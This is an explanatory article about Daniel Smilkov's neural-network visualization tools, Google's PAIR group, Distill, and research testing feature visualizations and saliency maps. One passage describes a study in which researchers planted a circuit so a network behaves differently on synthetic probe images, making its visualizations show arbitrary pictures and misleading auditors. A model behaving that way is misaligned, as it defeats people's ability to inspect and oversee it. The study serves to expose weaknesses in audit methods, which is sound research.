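# Daniel Smilkov's visual tools for understanding neural networks and Google's PAIR programme

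## Smilkov, the Big Picture group and the start of PAIR

Daniel Smilkov is a software engineer who, at Google between 2016 and 2019, built or helped to build several tools for looking inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. TensorFlow Playground is a small network that anyone can train in a web browser. The Embedding Projector draws a network's internal data as a cloud of points. SmoothGrad marks the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. A later search system for pathologists has sliders for finding images with more or less of some visible feature. Smilkov made all four with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, two specialists in data visualization, and a changing set of other colleagues. Viégas and Wattenberg also founded People + AI Research (PAIR), the Google initiative that took over their group and its tools in 2017.

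The tools exist because it is hard to tell why a trained network behaves as it does. A programmer can find the line responsible for what an ordinary program did, but a network's behaviour depends on numbers, often many millions of them, that no person chose and that people cannot interpret by looking at them.

### Networks, scores, gradients and embeddings

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic done by units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds the products and passes on the total. In many networks, the unit passes on zero if the total is negative.

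Suppose an "image" has only two pixels, with brightness 3 and 1, and two units read it:

- unit A = 2 × (first pixel) − (second pixel) = 5
- unit B = 4 × (second pixel) − (first pixel) = 1

The network uses these values to compute one number, called a class score, for each label it can give. Suppose the score for "cat" is 2A + B, which is 11, and the score for "dog" is A + 3B, which is 8. The network chooses the label with the highest score, so it classifies this image as a cat.

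Brightening the first pixel slightly, from 3 to 3.1, raises the cat score from 11 to 11.3, three times the change in the pixel. Brightening the second pixel instead, from 1 to 1.1, raises the score to 11.2, a rate of two. The list of these rates, (3, 2), is the gradient of the cat score. Colouring each pixel by the size of its rate produces a simple sensitivity map, or saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel seems to influence the score.

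A gradient applies only to the image it was computed for. If the network stays the same but its input changes to the pixels 0 and 2, unit A drops to zero and stops responding to small changes. The gradient of the cat score becomes (−1, 4), so brightening the first pixel now lowers the score.

The values of the two units for the first image, (5, 1), are that image's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent it. An embedding can be treated as a point in space. The slightly altered image, with pixels 3 and 1.1, is close by at (4.9, 1.4), while the image with pixels 0 and 2, whose highest score is "dog", is far away at (0, 8). With two units, the points can be drawn on paper. Real networks have many layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units, so a person can see their embeddings only through a projection, a drawing in two or three dimensions that has to distort something.

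The weights in this toy are made up. A real network gets its weights from training, in which a program starts with random weights and corrects them a little after each batch of labelled examples. The program also uses gradients to make these corrections, here the rates at which the network's error changes with each weight.

### Smilkov's career

Smilkov's first papers, from 2010 to 2014, were about networks other than neural networks. He and the physicist Ljupco Kocarev worked out how the pattern of contacts in a population affects the spread of an epidemic. According to a 2018 speaker biography from the conference organiser O'Reilly, he took a master's degree at the MIT Media Lab and then worked at Google on combining visualization and machine learning. The biography credits him with work on the Embedding Projector and on the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which draws the steps of a computation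 as a diagram. Both are part of TensorBoard, the inspection software that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

By 2018 he was a lead engineer on TensorFlow.js, which lets programmers write and run machine learning in JavaScript, the language of web pages. It grew out of an earlier library, deeplearn.js. In *Harness the Power of Machine Learning in Your Browser with Deeplearn.js*, Thorat and Smilkov (2017) gave the motive, which was that developing machine learning systems was often restricted to people with computing resources and the technical expertise to use the existing libraries. Using a browser removes much of that barrier because there is nothing to install, an advantage the Playground had relied on a year earlier.

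Nikhil Thorat, the post's other author, is second author on the Embedding Projector and SmoothGrad papers and on *TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019). Smilkov and Thorat then left Google, where each had spent a decade, according to McKay's *Databricks Acquires Lilac AI to Simplify Unstructured Data Evaluation for Generative AI*. They founded Lilac, a Boston company whose software helps developers manage the text they train AI models on. The data company Databricks bought Lilac in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks acquires AI dataset management startup Lilac* (2024).

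Smilkov's work on interpretability, the study of what networks compute and why, fills a fairly short part of his career. His list of preprints has three interpretability papers with him as first author, on the Embedding Projector (November 2016), SmoothGrad (June 2017) and the Playground (August 2017), and none after that. The TensorFlow.js paper of January 2019 is about engineering, and he was one of several co-authors on the pathologists' search system. He has made no known public statement on AI risk or alignment. His views on understanding networks have to be inferred from the papers, posts and software, nearly all of which he made with others.

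### From Big Picture to PAIR

Viégas and Wattenberg came to neural networks from public data visualization. They had led IBM's Visual Communication Lab, which made Many Eyes, a website where anyone could chart data, and then founded their own studio before joining Google, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Martin Wattenberg*. Their Google group, Big Picture, kept some of that public focus. The group's old home page lists a timeline of musical genres, a live map of denial-of-service attacks and a display of how posts spread through the Google+ social network, alongside tools for machine learning. The group said it aimed to make complex data "accessible, useful, and even fun".

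The Playground fits that description easily, but the group also wanted to make discoveries. On his web page *Machine Learning*, Wattenberg writes that he and his colleagues used the Embedding Projector as "a kind of scientific instrument". He gives the example of a translation system in which they found hints of a representation of meaning that did not depend on the language. Teaching and research set somewhat different standards for a visualization. A teaching picture succeeds if it helps people understand an idea, but an instrument has to be right about the particular network being studied, and a clear, attractive image is no evidence that it is.

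The Playground and the Embedding Projector, both from 2016, and the SmoothGrad paper of June 2017 came from the Big Picture group before Google announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. A month after the announcement, Thorat and Smilkov still signed their post as members of the "Google Big Picture Team", although they presented the work as part of PAIR. Big Picture's site eventually carried a notice that the group was now part of PAIR and that the site was no longer maintained.

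In the founding announcement, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, gave the aim as to "study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems". They divided the research by who would use it:

- Engineers and researchers, who need tools and teaching materials for building and understanding machine learning systems.
- Experts in other fields, with doctors, technicians, designers, farmers and musicians as the examples, whose work AI might support.
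- Everyday users, for whom the questions were how to make machine learning inclusive and whether design could open up new uses.

Smilkov's tools fit this scheme fairly easily, although most of them are older than it. The Embedding Projector is for engineers and researchers, the medical search system is for experts, and the Playground is for anyone with a browser. SmoothGrad is harder to place because it is a method for researchers, but its output is a picture that a layperson will feel able to read.

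PAIR started with 12 full-time staff and two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Its first release was Facets, two programs that display the data engineers use to train a system. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine learning differs from ordinary software because engineers have to debug the data as well as the code. Years later, Lilac's product served much the same purpose.

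PAIR still exists, though Google has moved it around. In May 2023 its co-leads were Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry, whose *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023) placed it inside Google Research's team for responsible AI and human-centred technology. Wattenberg, now a Harvard professor, describes himself on his Berkman Klein Center page as a part-time member of "Google DeepMind's PAIR", which puts it in the company's main AI laboratory. PAIR's own site, Google's *We are Designers*, calls it only a multidisciplinary team at Google. Viégas is also a Harvard professor and remains a principal scientist at Google, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Fernanda Viégas*. At Harvard the two run the Insight + Interaction Lab, whose researchers have applied the old Big Picture idea to a newer kind of network by building a dashboard that shows what a chatbot's internal state encodes about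 its user's age, gender or class.

### Distill and explanation as research

Around the same time, some of the group's colleagues were trying to change how researchers publish. Distill was an online machine learning journal whose articles could include diagrams that let readers change a setting and watch the result. Nielsen (2017), writing in *Distill* at its launch, reported that the founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team. Carter is also the second author of the Playground paper.

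Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, argued that human understanding is part of science, and that notations, visualizations and explanations are contributions to it in their own right. Existing journals and conferences had no place for interactive work, so people who made it got little academic credit. Two days later, Olah and Carter (2017) made a fuller, partly quantitative argument in *Research Debt*. In a field of N people, each person spends effort a explaining their own ideas and effort b understanding each colleague's, for a total of roughly a + bN. As the field grows, bN becomes the larger term, and people cope by specialising until the field fragments. Putting more effort into a reduces every b, and the extra effort is small compared with what it saves. Saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves more than a day in total. Olah and Carter thought many researchers wanted to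 do this work but lacked a career in which it counted.

Distill was independent of Google, and its partners included OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator's research arm, but it shared people and taste with the Big Picture group. Viégas and Wattenberg, with Ian Johnson, published *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* there (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016). It is an interactive guide to how people can misread the results of a popular projection method, and it thanks Smilkov for comments and Carter for design and editing. Viégas and Wattenberg also commented on *Research Debt* before it appeared. Emily Reif, a co-author of the Embedding Projector paper, later co-wrote an introduction to neural networks that process graphs for the journal. Distill's list of contents includes no article by Smilkov.

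Colleagues who shared a taste still disagreed about methods. Carter co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which gives saliency maps as an example of "impoverished interfaces" that leave much of the value of interpretability research unused. It proposes combining several techniques in one interface. SmoothGrad, published the year before, is a method for improving saliency maps.

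By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, though the editors conceded in Distill (2018) that a journal publishing so few papers can more easily limit itself to ones with impact. Some articles came with notebooks, pages of runnable code that reproduce a diagram and let the reader alter the experiment. Over 6,000 people opened one, about 3% of those who viewed those articles, which suggests that interactive material leads few readers to experiment.

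Volunteer editors were spending 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article and then had to decide whether to accept it. On 2 July 2021 the team announced a one-year pause, open to extension, citing burnout and a loss of faith in the original plan. In Distill (2021) the editors wrote that having a journal had done little to change how seriously institutions took unconventional work, because open-minded institutions would accept a good article wherever it appeared and conservative ones had not changed their views. They had also come to think that authors mainly lacked time and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill that such articles demand, rather than a venue. Papers already under review went ahead, and the last issue is from September 2021. Distill now describes the hiatus as indefinite and takes no submissions.

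## TensorFlow Playground and the Embedding Projector

The network in TensorFlow Playground takes the coordinates of a point in a square, x1 and x2, and usually sorts such points into two classes. A diagram shows the units as small boxes, with inputs on the left and the output on the right. The curves between the boxes represent weights, with thicker curves for larger weights and colour showing their sign. When the user presses play, the network trains and the diagram changes with it.

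The new idea was to put a heatmap inside every box, colouring each point of the square by the value the unit computes there. In the first layer, the heatmaps mostly show the square split along a straight line. Later layers combine those splits into bent or closed regions, and a user can follow the construction from left to right.

Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, explain that they chose the controls based on experience teaching software engineers. Users can pick one of four synthetic datasets, from well-separated clusters to interleaved spirals, and add noise to it. They can change the number of layers and units, the size of each training correction, and the activation function, which is the rule that turns a unit's total into its output. The page's address updates with every change, so users can share an experiment by copying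 the link. Teachers can also hide controls that a lesson does not need.

Suppose one class fills a disc in the middle of the square and the other surrounds it. A single unit that reads x1 and x2 can only split the square along a straight line, and no straight line separates a disc from its surroundings. One solution is a hidden layer with at least three units, whose lines together can fence off the middle. Another is to switch on two extra inputs that the Playground offers, x1² and x2². One unit can then compute

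score = x1² + x2² − 0.25

which is negative inside a circle of radius 0.5 and positive outside it. The point (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.07, so it is inside. The point (0.6, 0.2) scores 0.36 + 0.04 − 0.25 = +0.15, so it is outside. The unit still only adds up weighted inputs. The curve comes entirely from the choice of inputs, and a student can discover this in a few clicks.

Smilkov and colleagues claimed that the tool lets novices "quickly build an intuition about neural nets". Their evidence was informal, and they reported no controlled study of what users learned. They had used shared links to build step-by-step tutorials and had seen onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed on the spirals, a dataset that people on Reddit had competed to solve. According to *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018), Google later built the Playground into its machine learning course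 for employees, which it then opened to the public. This is decent evidence that teachers found the tool useful, but weaker evidence that it helped their students.

### From a full map to a single peak

When a network has two inputs, a heatmap completely describes a unit. The square covers every input in the permitted range, and a grid of 100 by 100 colours misses only what happens between grid points. Three inputs would need a million values at the same resolution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and even if each could only be on or off, the number of possible images would have more than 45,000 digits.

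Researchers can't map a unit's value for every possible image, so they look for an image that makes the value as high as possible. Feature visualization starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's value with respect to the pixels, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that value, and repeats. The raw results look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother, more natural pictures. The best-known version comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, who applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. The accompanying Google Research blog post, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), described a network that detects edges, uses them to detect textures, and then detects patterns and parts of objects.

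A map of a unit's output contains much more information than the output's peak. Over a square that runs from −1 to 1 each way, the circle unit has its maximum, 1.75, at the four corners and its minimum, −0.25, at the centre. A unit that computes |x1| + |x2| − 0.25 has the same extremes in the same places, so someone who knew only the extremes could not tell the two apart. But the second unit's boundary is a diamond, and it puts (0.3, 0.3) outside at +0.35, while the circle unit puts it inside at −0.07.

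Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. For any rule that predicts a unit's responses from its extreme inputs and their values, there is a neural network unit with those same extremes for which the rule is wrong by half the unit's full range on at least one input. In the worst case, then, the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. Among the kinds of function they studied, full guarantees exist only for trivial ones, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

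The theorem is about the worst case, and the problem might be milder in ordinary networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested one. They fed Inception V1's pictures for whole classes back into the network. If a "cat" picture explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do in each layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Been Kim, a co-author of SmoothGrad, was one of the study's two senior authors.

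Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can manipulate its feature visualizations. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and changes the network's behaviour to match. This let them make the last layer's visualizations show arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa, while top-1 accuracy (how often the first answer is right) fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor who relied on feature visualization would see whatever the builder wanted. The researchers recommend the method for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

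Even without sabotage, the optimizer tends to produce images unlike any photograph. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimized image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did.

### Do the pictures help people?

A picture can help a person guess what a unit responds to even if the network processes that picture in an unusual way. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic reference images they were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs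 that strongly activate the unit, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 replicated the result, and experts did no better in it than laypeople.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that synthetic pictures had no clear advantage over photographs in helping people predict what activates a unit. Defenders of feature visualization could have expected one, because photographs mix causes with coincidences (a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face), whereas optimization should isolate what drives the unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covered in a different place, and predicted which would activate the unit more. Their accuracy was 68% with synthetic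 pictures, 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images.

Other networks had the same problem. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures in every model where the researchers compared the two, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

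More recent work casts doubt on the forced-choice test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently because they used the weakly activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to. The scores in the earlier studies therefore probably overstate how well people understood the units, and comparisons between models are shaky. The gap between photographs and synthetic pictures is more reliable, because both conditions used the same network and the same task.

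Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with a harder task. For a given feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature appears in them, then clicked where they expected it in a new image. Across six vision models and 377 participants, the large general-purpose models mostly scored below an older-style model of the same size. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features in words, but that model came last on the clicking task. The study did not isolate the synthetic picture's contribution, but its results are a reason not to judge any of these displays by how clear they feel.

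The pictures themselves have improved. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that a standard network correctly classified only 21% of the pictures made for its own classes with the 2017 Distill approach, but 99.9% of those made with their method. Their method adjusts an image until the activations it causes inside the network have the same statistical distribution as those of real reference photographs, rather than maximising an activation. The 58 participants in their study also rated the new pictures as clearer and described them more accurately. But a picture fitted to photographs of dogs will look like a dog partly because of the photographs, so being recognisable does not by itself show that a picture is faithful to the network.

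*VITAL* includes as evidence a flattened plot of the network's embedding, the kind of plot the Embedding Projector was built to make. Photographs of five dog breeds form five clusters. VITAL's pictures fall inside those clusters, while the older method's pictures bunch together in one spot far from any photograph.

### How the Embedding Projector works

Before describing their design, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, report informal interviews with engineers and researchers at Google. Three wishes kept coming up:

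- To inspect a point's nearest neighbours. Someone building a music recommender would want "Stairway to Heaven" to be near "Whole Lotta Love" and far from "Let It Go".
- To see the overall shape of the data and find large clusters.
- To find directions that mean something, such as the step from "man" to "woman" in an embedding of words.

The Projector, which Google released in December 2016, runs in a browser and shows the points in two or three dimensions. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. Users can also isolate a group of points and rerun the projection on it.

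The Embedding Projector offers three kinds of projection. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The Projector computes ten of these directions, and the user chooses two or three as axes for the plot.

The second projection, t-SNE, scatters the points on the page and then moves them as if by physical forces. Every point repels every other, and each is pulled towards the points that were its neighbours in the original space. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours pull on each point. Smilkov (2016), in *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*, recommended PCA for seeing the internal structure of an embedding and t-SNE for seeing local neighbourhoods and clusters.

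For the third, users define an axis by typing two searches. The program averages the points that match each search and draws the axis from one average, or centroid, to the other. In Smilkov's example, which used 35,000 phrases common in emails, an axis from "yes" to "yeah" spread the neighbours of "See attachments." from formal to casual.

Suppose an embedding has three dimensions and the searches match two phrases each:

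- "yes" matches (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), with centroid (3, 2, 2)
- "yeah" matches (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), with centroid (1, 1, 1)

The axis is the difference between the two centroids, (2, 1, 1). To place a phrase on it, the program multiplies the phrase's coordinates by these numbers and adds the products (dividing by the axis's length would only change the units). The "yes" centroid scores 10 and the "yeah" centroid scores 4. A phrase at (3, 1, 0) scores 6 + 1 + 0 = 7, exactly halfway. A phrase at (0, 5, 2) also scores 7, although the two phrases are about 5.4 apart in the original space, more than twice the distance between the centroids. This happens because any tone axis of this kind ignores differences perpendicular to it. Concept activation vectors, from later work, are also directions defined from examples, but computing them involves training a classifier.

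### What a projection has to distort

No method can avoid the problem entirely. In a plane, three points can all be at distance 1 from each other, forming a triangle, but a fourth can't be at distance 1 from all three. The only point equally far from the three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 away from each. Four equidistant points need three dimensions and five need four, so even the Projector's 3D view can't show five accurately. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions can contain hundreds of such points.

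Each method therefore loses some of the data's structure. PCA can put distant points on top of each other, as in the email example, but it never pushes points further apart than they were. t-SNE mostly keeps close neighbours together but preserves almost nothing else. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, the Distill guide by two of the Projector's makers, demonstrates the consequences on artificial data whose true structure is known. The sizes of clusters in the plot and the distances between them may mean nothing, random data can form convincing clumps, and changing the perplexity can change the whole plot.

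This is slightly at odds with the Projector paper, where Smilkov and colleagues say that t-SNE supports the study of global geometry as well as neighbourhoods. Finding clusters is reasonable if the user then checks them, but the guide warns against reading meaning into their arrangement.

The guide's examples are small and carefully constructed, so they leave open how badly real plots go wrong. Biologists, who use t-SNE to map large numbers of cells by gene activity, have found the same faults in real data, especially misplaced global structure. They have improved the method by starting from a PCA layout instead of random positions, which preserves more of the large-scale arrangement. Combining several neighbourhood sizes also helps. A low-dimensional plot still cannot preserve every distance in the data, so a claim about distance needs to be checked in the original space.

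### The "interlingua" in Google's translator

The group's best-known scientific use of the Projector was to study a translation network. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained single networks on several language pairs at once, with a marker at the start of each sentence for the target language. The networks could then translate between pairs they had never seen together in training, such as Portuguese to Spanish. Thorat, Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote the paper, but Smilkov did not.

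The team tested whether sentences with the same meaning had similar representations regardless of language. They took 74 sentences available in English, Japanese and Korean and had a network translate each version into the other two languages, for 444 translations. At each step of a translation, the network forms a context vector, a weighted summary of the source sentence. The Projector plotted all 9,978 context vectors using t-SNE. The points clustered by meaning, and one cluster, for a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, contained points from all three source languages.

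The clusters suggest a shared representation mainly because they mix source languages. Each sentence was translated into two languages, so some strands in a cluster have an identical source and would probably lie close together anyway. Without some shared representation, it is harder to explain why strands from different source languages also lie close together. Counting how often a vector's nearest neighbours in the original space came from another language would have tested this directly, but the published case for the three-language network relies on the picture.

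A second network, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, gave a messier result. Many of its Portuguese-to-Spanish translations, a pair it had not been trained on, sat in a large separate cluster. This time Johnson and colleagues went back to the original 1,024 dimensions. They measured how far each Portuguese-to-Spanish translation lay from a translation of the same sentence in a trained language pair, and compared that distance with the translation's quality score. The correlation was −0.42, so translations that lay further away tended to be worse, though distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in quality. They used the projection soundly, taking a hypothesis from the picture and then testing it with a measurement, which gave it moderate support.

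The paper's abstract mentions "hints" of a universal interlingua, a representation of meaning common to all languages, but its conclusion states more firmly that the pictures show the models learning "a form of interlingua". Wattenberg's project page, *Selected Research*, is closer to the evidence, saying only that the network "may be learning" a language-independent representation. One well-clustered plot and one partly separated plot support a shared representation for some sentences in some networks, but not a universal language.

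### Later tools

Despite its name, the Playground never ran on TensorFlow, which did not work in a browser, so Smilkov and colleagues wrote a small library instead. TensorFlow.js later meant that other developers didn't have to write their own. *Selected Research* credits Wattenberg's team with starting TensorFlow.js, which is fast enough for live training because it uses the computer's graphics chip.

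GAN Lab, which Thorat, Viégas and Wattenberg built with two researchers at Georgia Tech, runs on TensorFlow.js. It teaches generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell fake from real. Users can pause training and step through it, watching the fake points move towards the real ones. Kahng and colleagues kept the data two-dimensional because more dimensions would have required a projection and distracted beginners. Like the Playground, GAN Lab shows a complete model but is limited to toy problems.

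Debus, Issel and Tscharke (2025), in *Quantum Machine Learning Playground*, credit TensorFlow Playground as the inspiration for their browser tool about a classifier that runs on a quantum computer. Their tool is also limited by how much can be shown visually. The state of one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, fits on the surface of a sphere, so a user can see all of it. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, and they had to invent a new kind of diagram to show just two qubits.

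The Embedding Projector's influence is harder to trace. Newer viewers, such as Nomic's Atlas and Apple's Embedding Atlas, also let users explore embeddings as maps in a browser, but this similarity does not prove that their makers borrowed the design.

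## SmoothGrad and the tests of saliency maps

On a real photograph, a sensitivity map made from the plain gradient, as in the two-pixel example, looks messy. Bright pixels gather roughly around the object, but many others lie scattered over the image for no visible reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a remedy that takes only a few lines of code:

1. Make n copies of the image.
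2. Add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the ordinary sensitivity map of each noisy copy.
4. Average the n maps, pixel by pixel.

If M(x) is the map of image x for a chosen class, and each ε is a new draw of noise, then

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

The user chooses the noise level, σ, and the number of noisy copies, n. On Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values removed much of the speckle and kept the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied between images. More copies gave a smoother map, with little visible change beyond 50.

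### Why averaging might help

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that a class score fluctuates in small, meaningless ways. They altered a photograph in tiny steps towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply.

A function with one input shows how this can happen. Take

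S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

If a class score depends on an input x as x + sin(1000x)/1000, it stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its gradient, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2. Where the gradient is zero, a sensitivity map would mark the input as irrelevant even though the score rises steadily with it.

Averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.01 gives about 1, give or take 0.1. One ripple is about 0.006 wide, so the noise spreads the copies over several ripples and the cosines mostly cancel. With σ = 0.0001, all the copies would sit on the same part of one ripple, and averaging would change almost nothing.

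Blurring the function before taking its gradient gives the same answer. Replacing each value of S with an average of the values around it, weighted by the same bell curve, removes the ripple and leaves a line with slope 1. With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of this blurred function, so a smoothed map accurately describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes. The blurred function's gradient better predicts the effect of large changes, such as raising x by 0.05, which raises the score by about 0.05. The raw gradient is more accurate for a change of 0.0001.

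### What the 2017 paper left open

Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on plain backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. SmoothGrad also seemed better at separating the evidence for each object in images with two, such as a cat and a dog. Training a network on noisy images made its maps cleaner too, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

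They made all these comparisons by eye because there was no ground truth to check the maps against. They also admitted that a cleaner map might be less accurate, writing that "a priori we cannot determine if this noise reflects an underlying truth". Even if the speckle was meaningless, they thought their explanation could be wrong, since random noise might affect some textures more than others.

The paper's practical lessons are about display choices that change what a viewer sees while the network stays the same:

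- **Sign.** A dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients where a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones. For varied photographs, taking absolute values gave clearer pictures. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is useful.
- **Outliers.** A few pixels have gradients far above the rest. If the colour scale runs up to the largest of them, the map may look almost entirely black. Capping values at the 99th percentile fixes this.
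- **Multiplying by the input.** Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. In a purely linear model this gives the pixel's contribution to the score. But if black is stored as 0, a black ball can never light up, and a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

### Randomizing the network

A year later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed tests that do not need a correct map for comparison. Been Kim co-wrote both papers, and the 2018 team used PAIR's implementations of the methods.

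The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training set but no better than chance on new images. If the two networks produce similar maps, the method cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

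Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed as the weights became random. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from a late layer of the network. SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients also changed substantially when the network was trained on random labels.

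The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values in its maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, a bird's outline was still visible, and the maps' absolute values still correlated with those of the originals. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. Taking absolute values, which had made SmoothGrad's pictures clearer, can therefore hide evidence that a network has changed.

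A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights but may still misrepresent what they do. Failing can also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each image combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Maps from an untrained network highlighted both photographs. After training, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso.

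Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to learning, at least in the examples shown. This undermines a general ranking of methods based on the original test, though it is little help to someone with an X-ray whose map looks the same for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

The kind of data also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. On images, the version with multiplication kept the picture's outline when the weights were randomized, while the version without it soon looked random. On text, both versions changed after the first layer was randomized. This supports the 2017 warning about multiplication, since the lasting outline came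 largely from the photograph.

### Removing the pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether accuracy falls. But a photograph with many blanked pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, and that alone can greatly reduce its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that blanking a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, cut accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on images blanked in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

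Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest should leave the new network little useful information, so lower accuracy indicates a better map. The table gives the average accuracy of five retrained networks after 90% of the pixels were removed from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101).

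| How pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| At random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Classic SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Classic SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map and far worse than chance. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left bird photographs almost as easy to classify as intact ones. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy map before averaging, did far better than chance. So did VarGrad, which measures how much the noisy maps vary.

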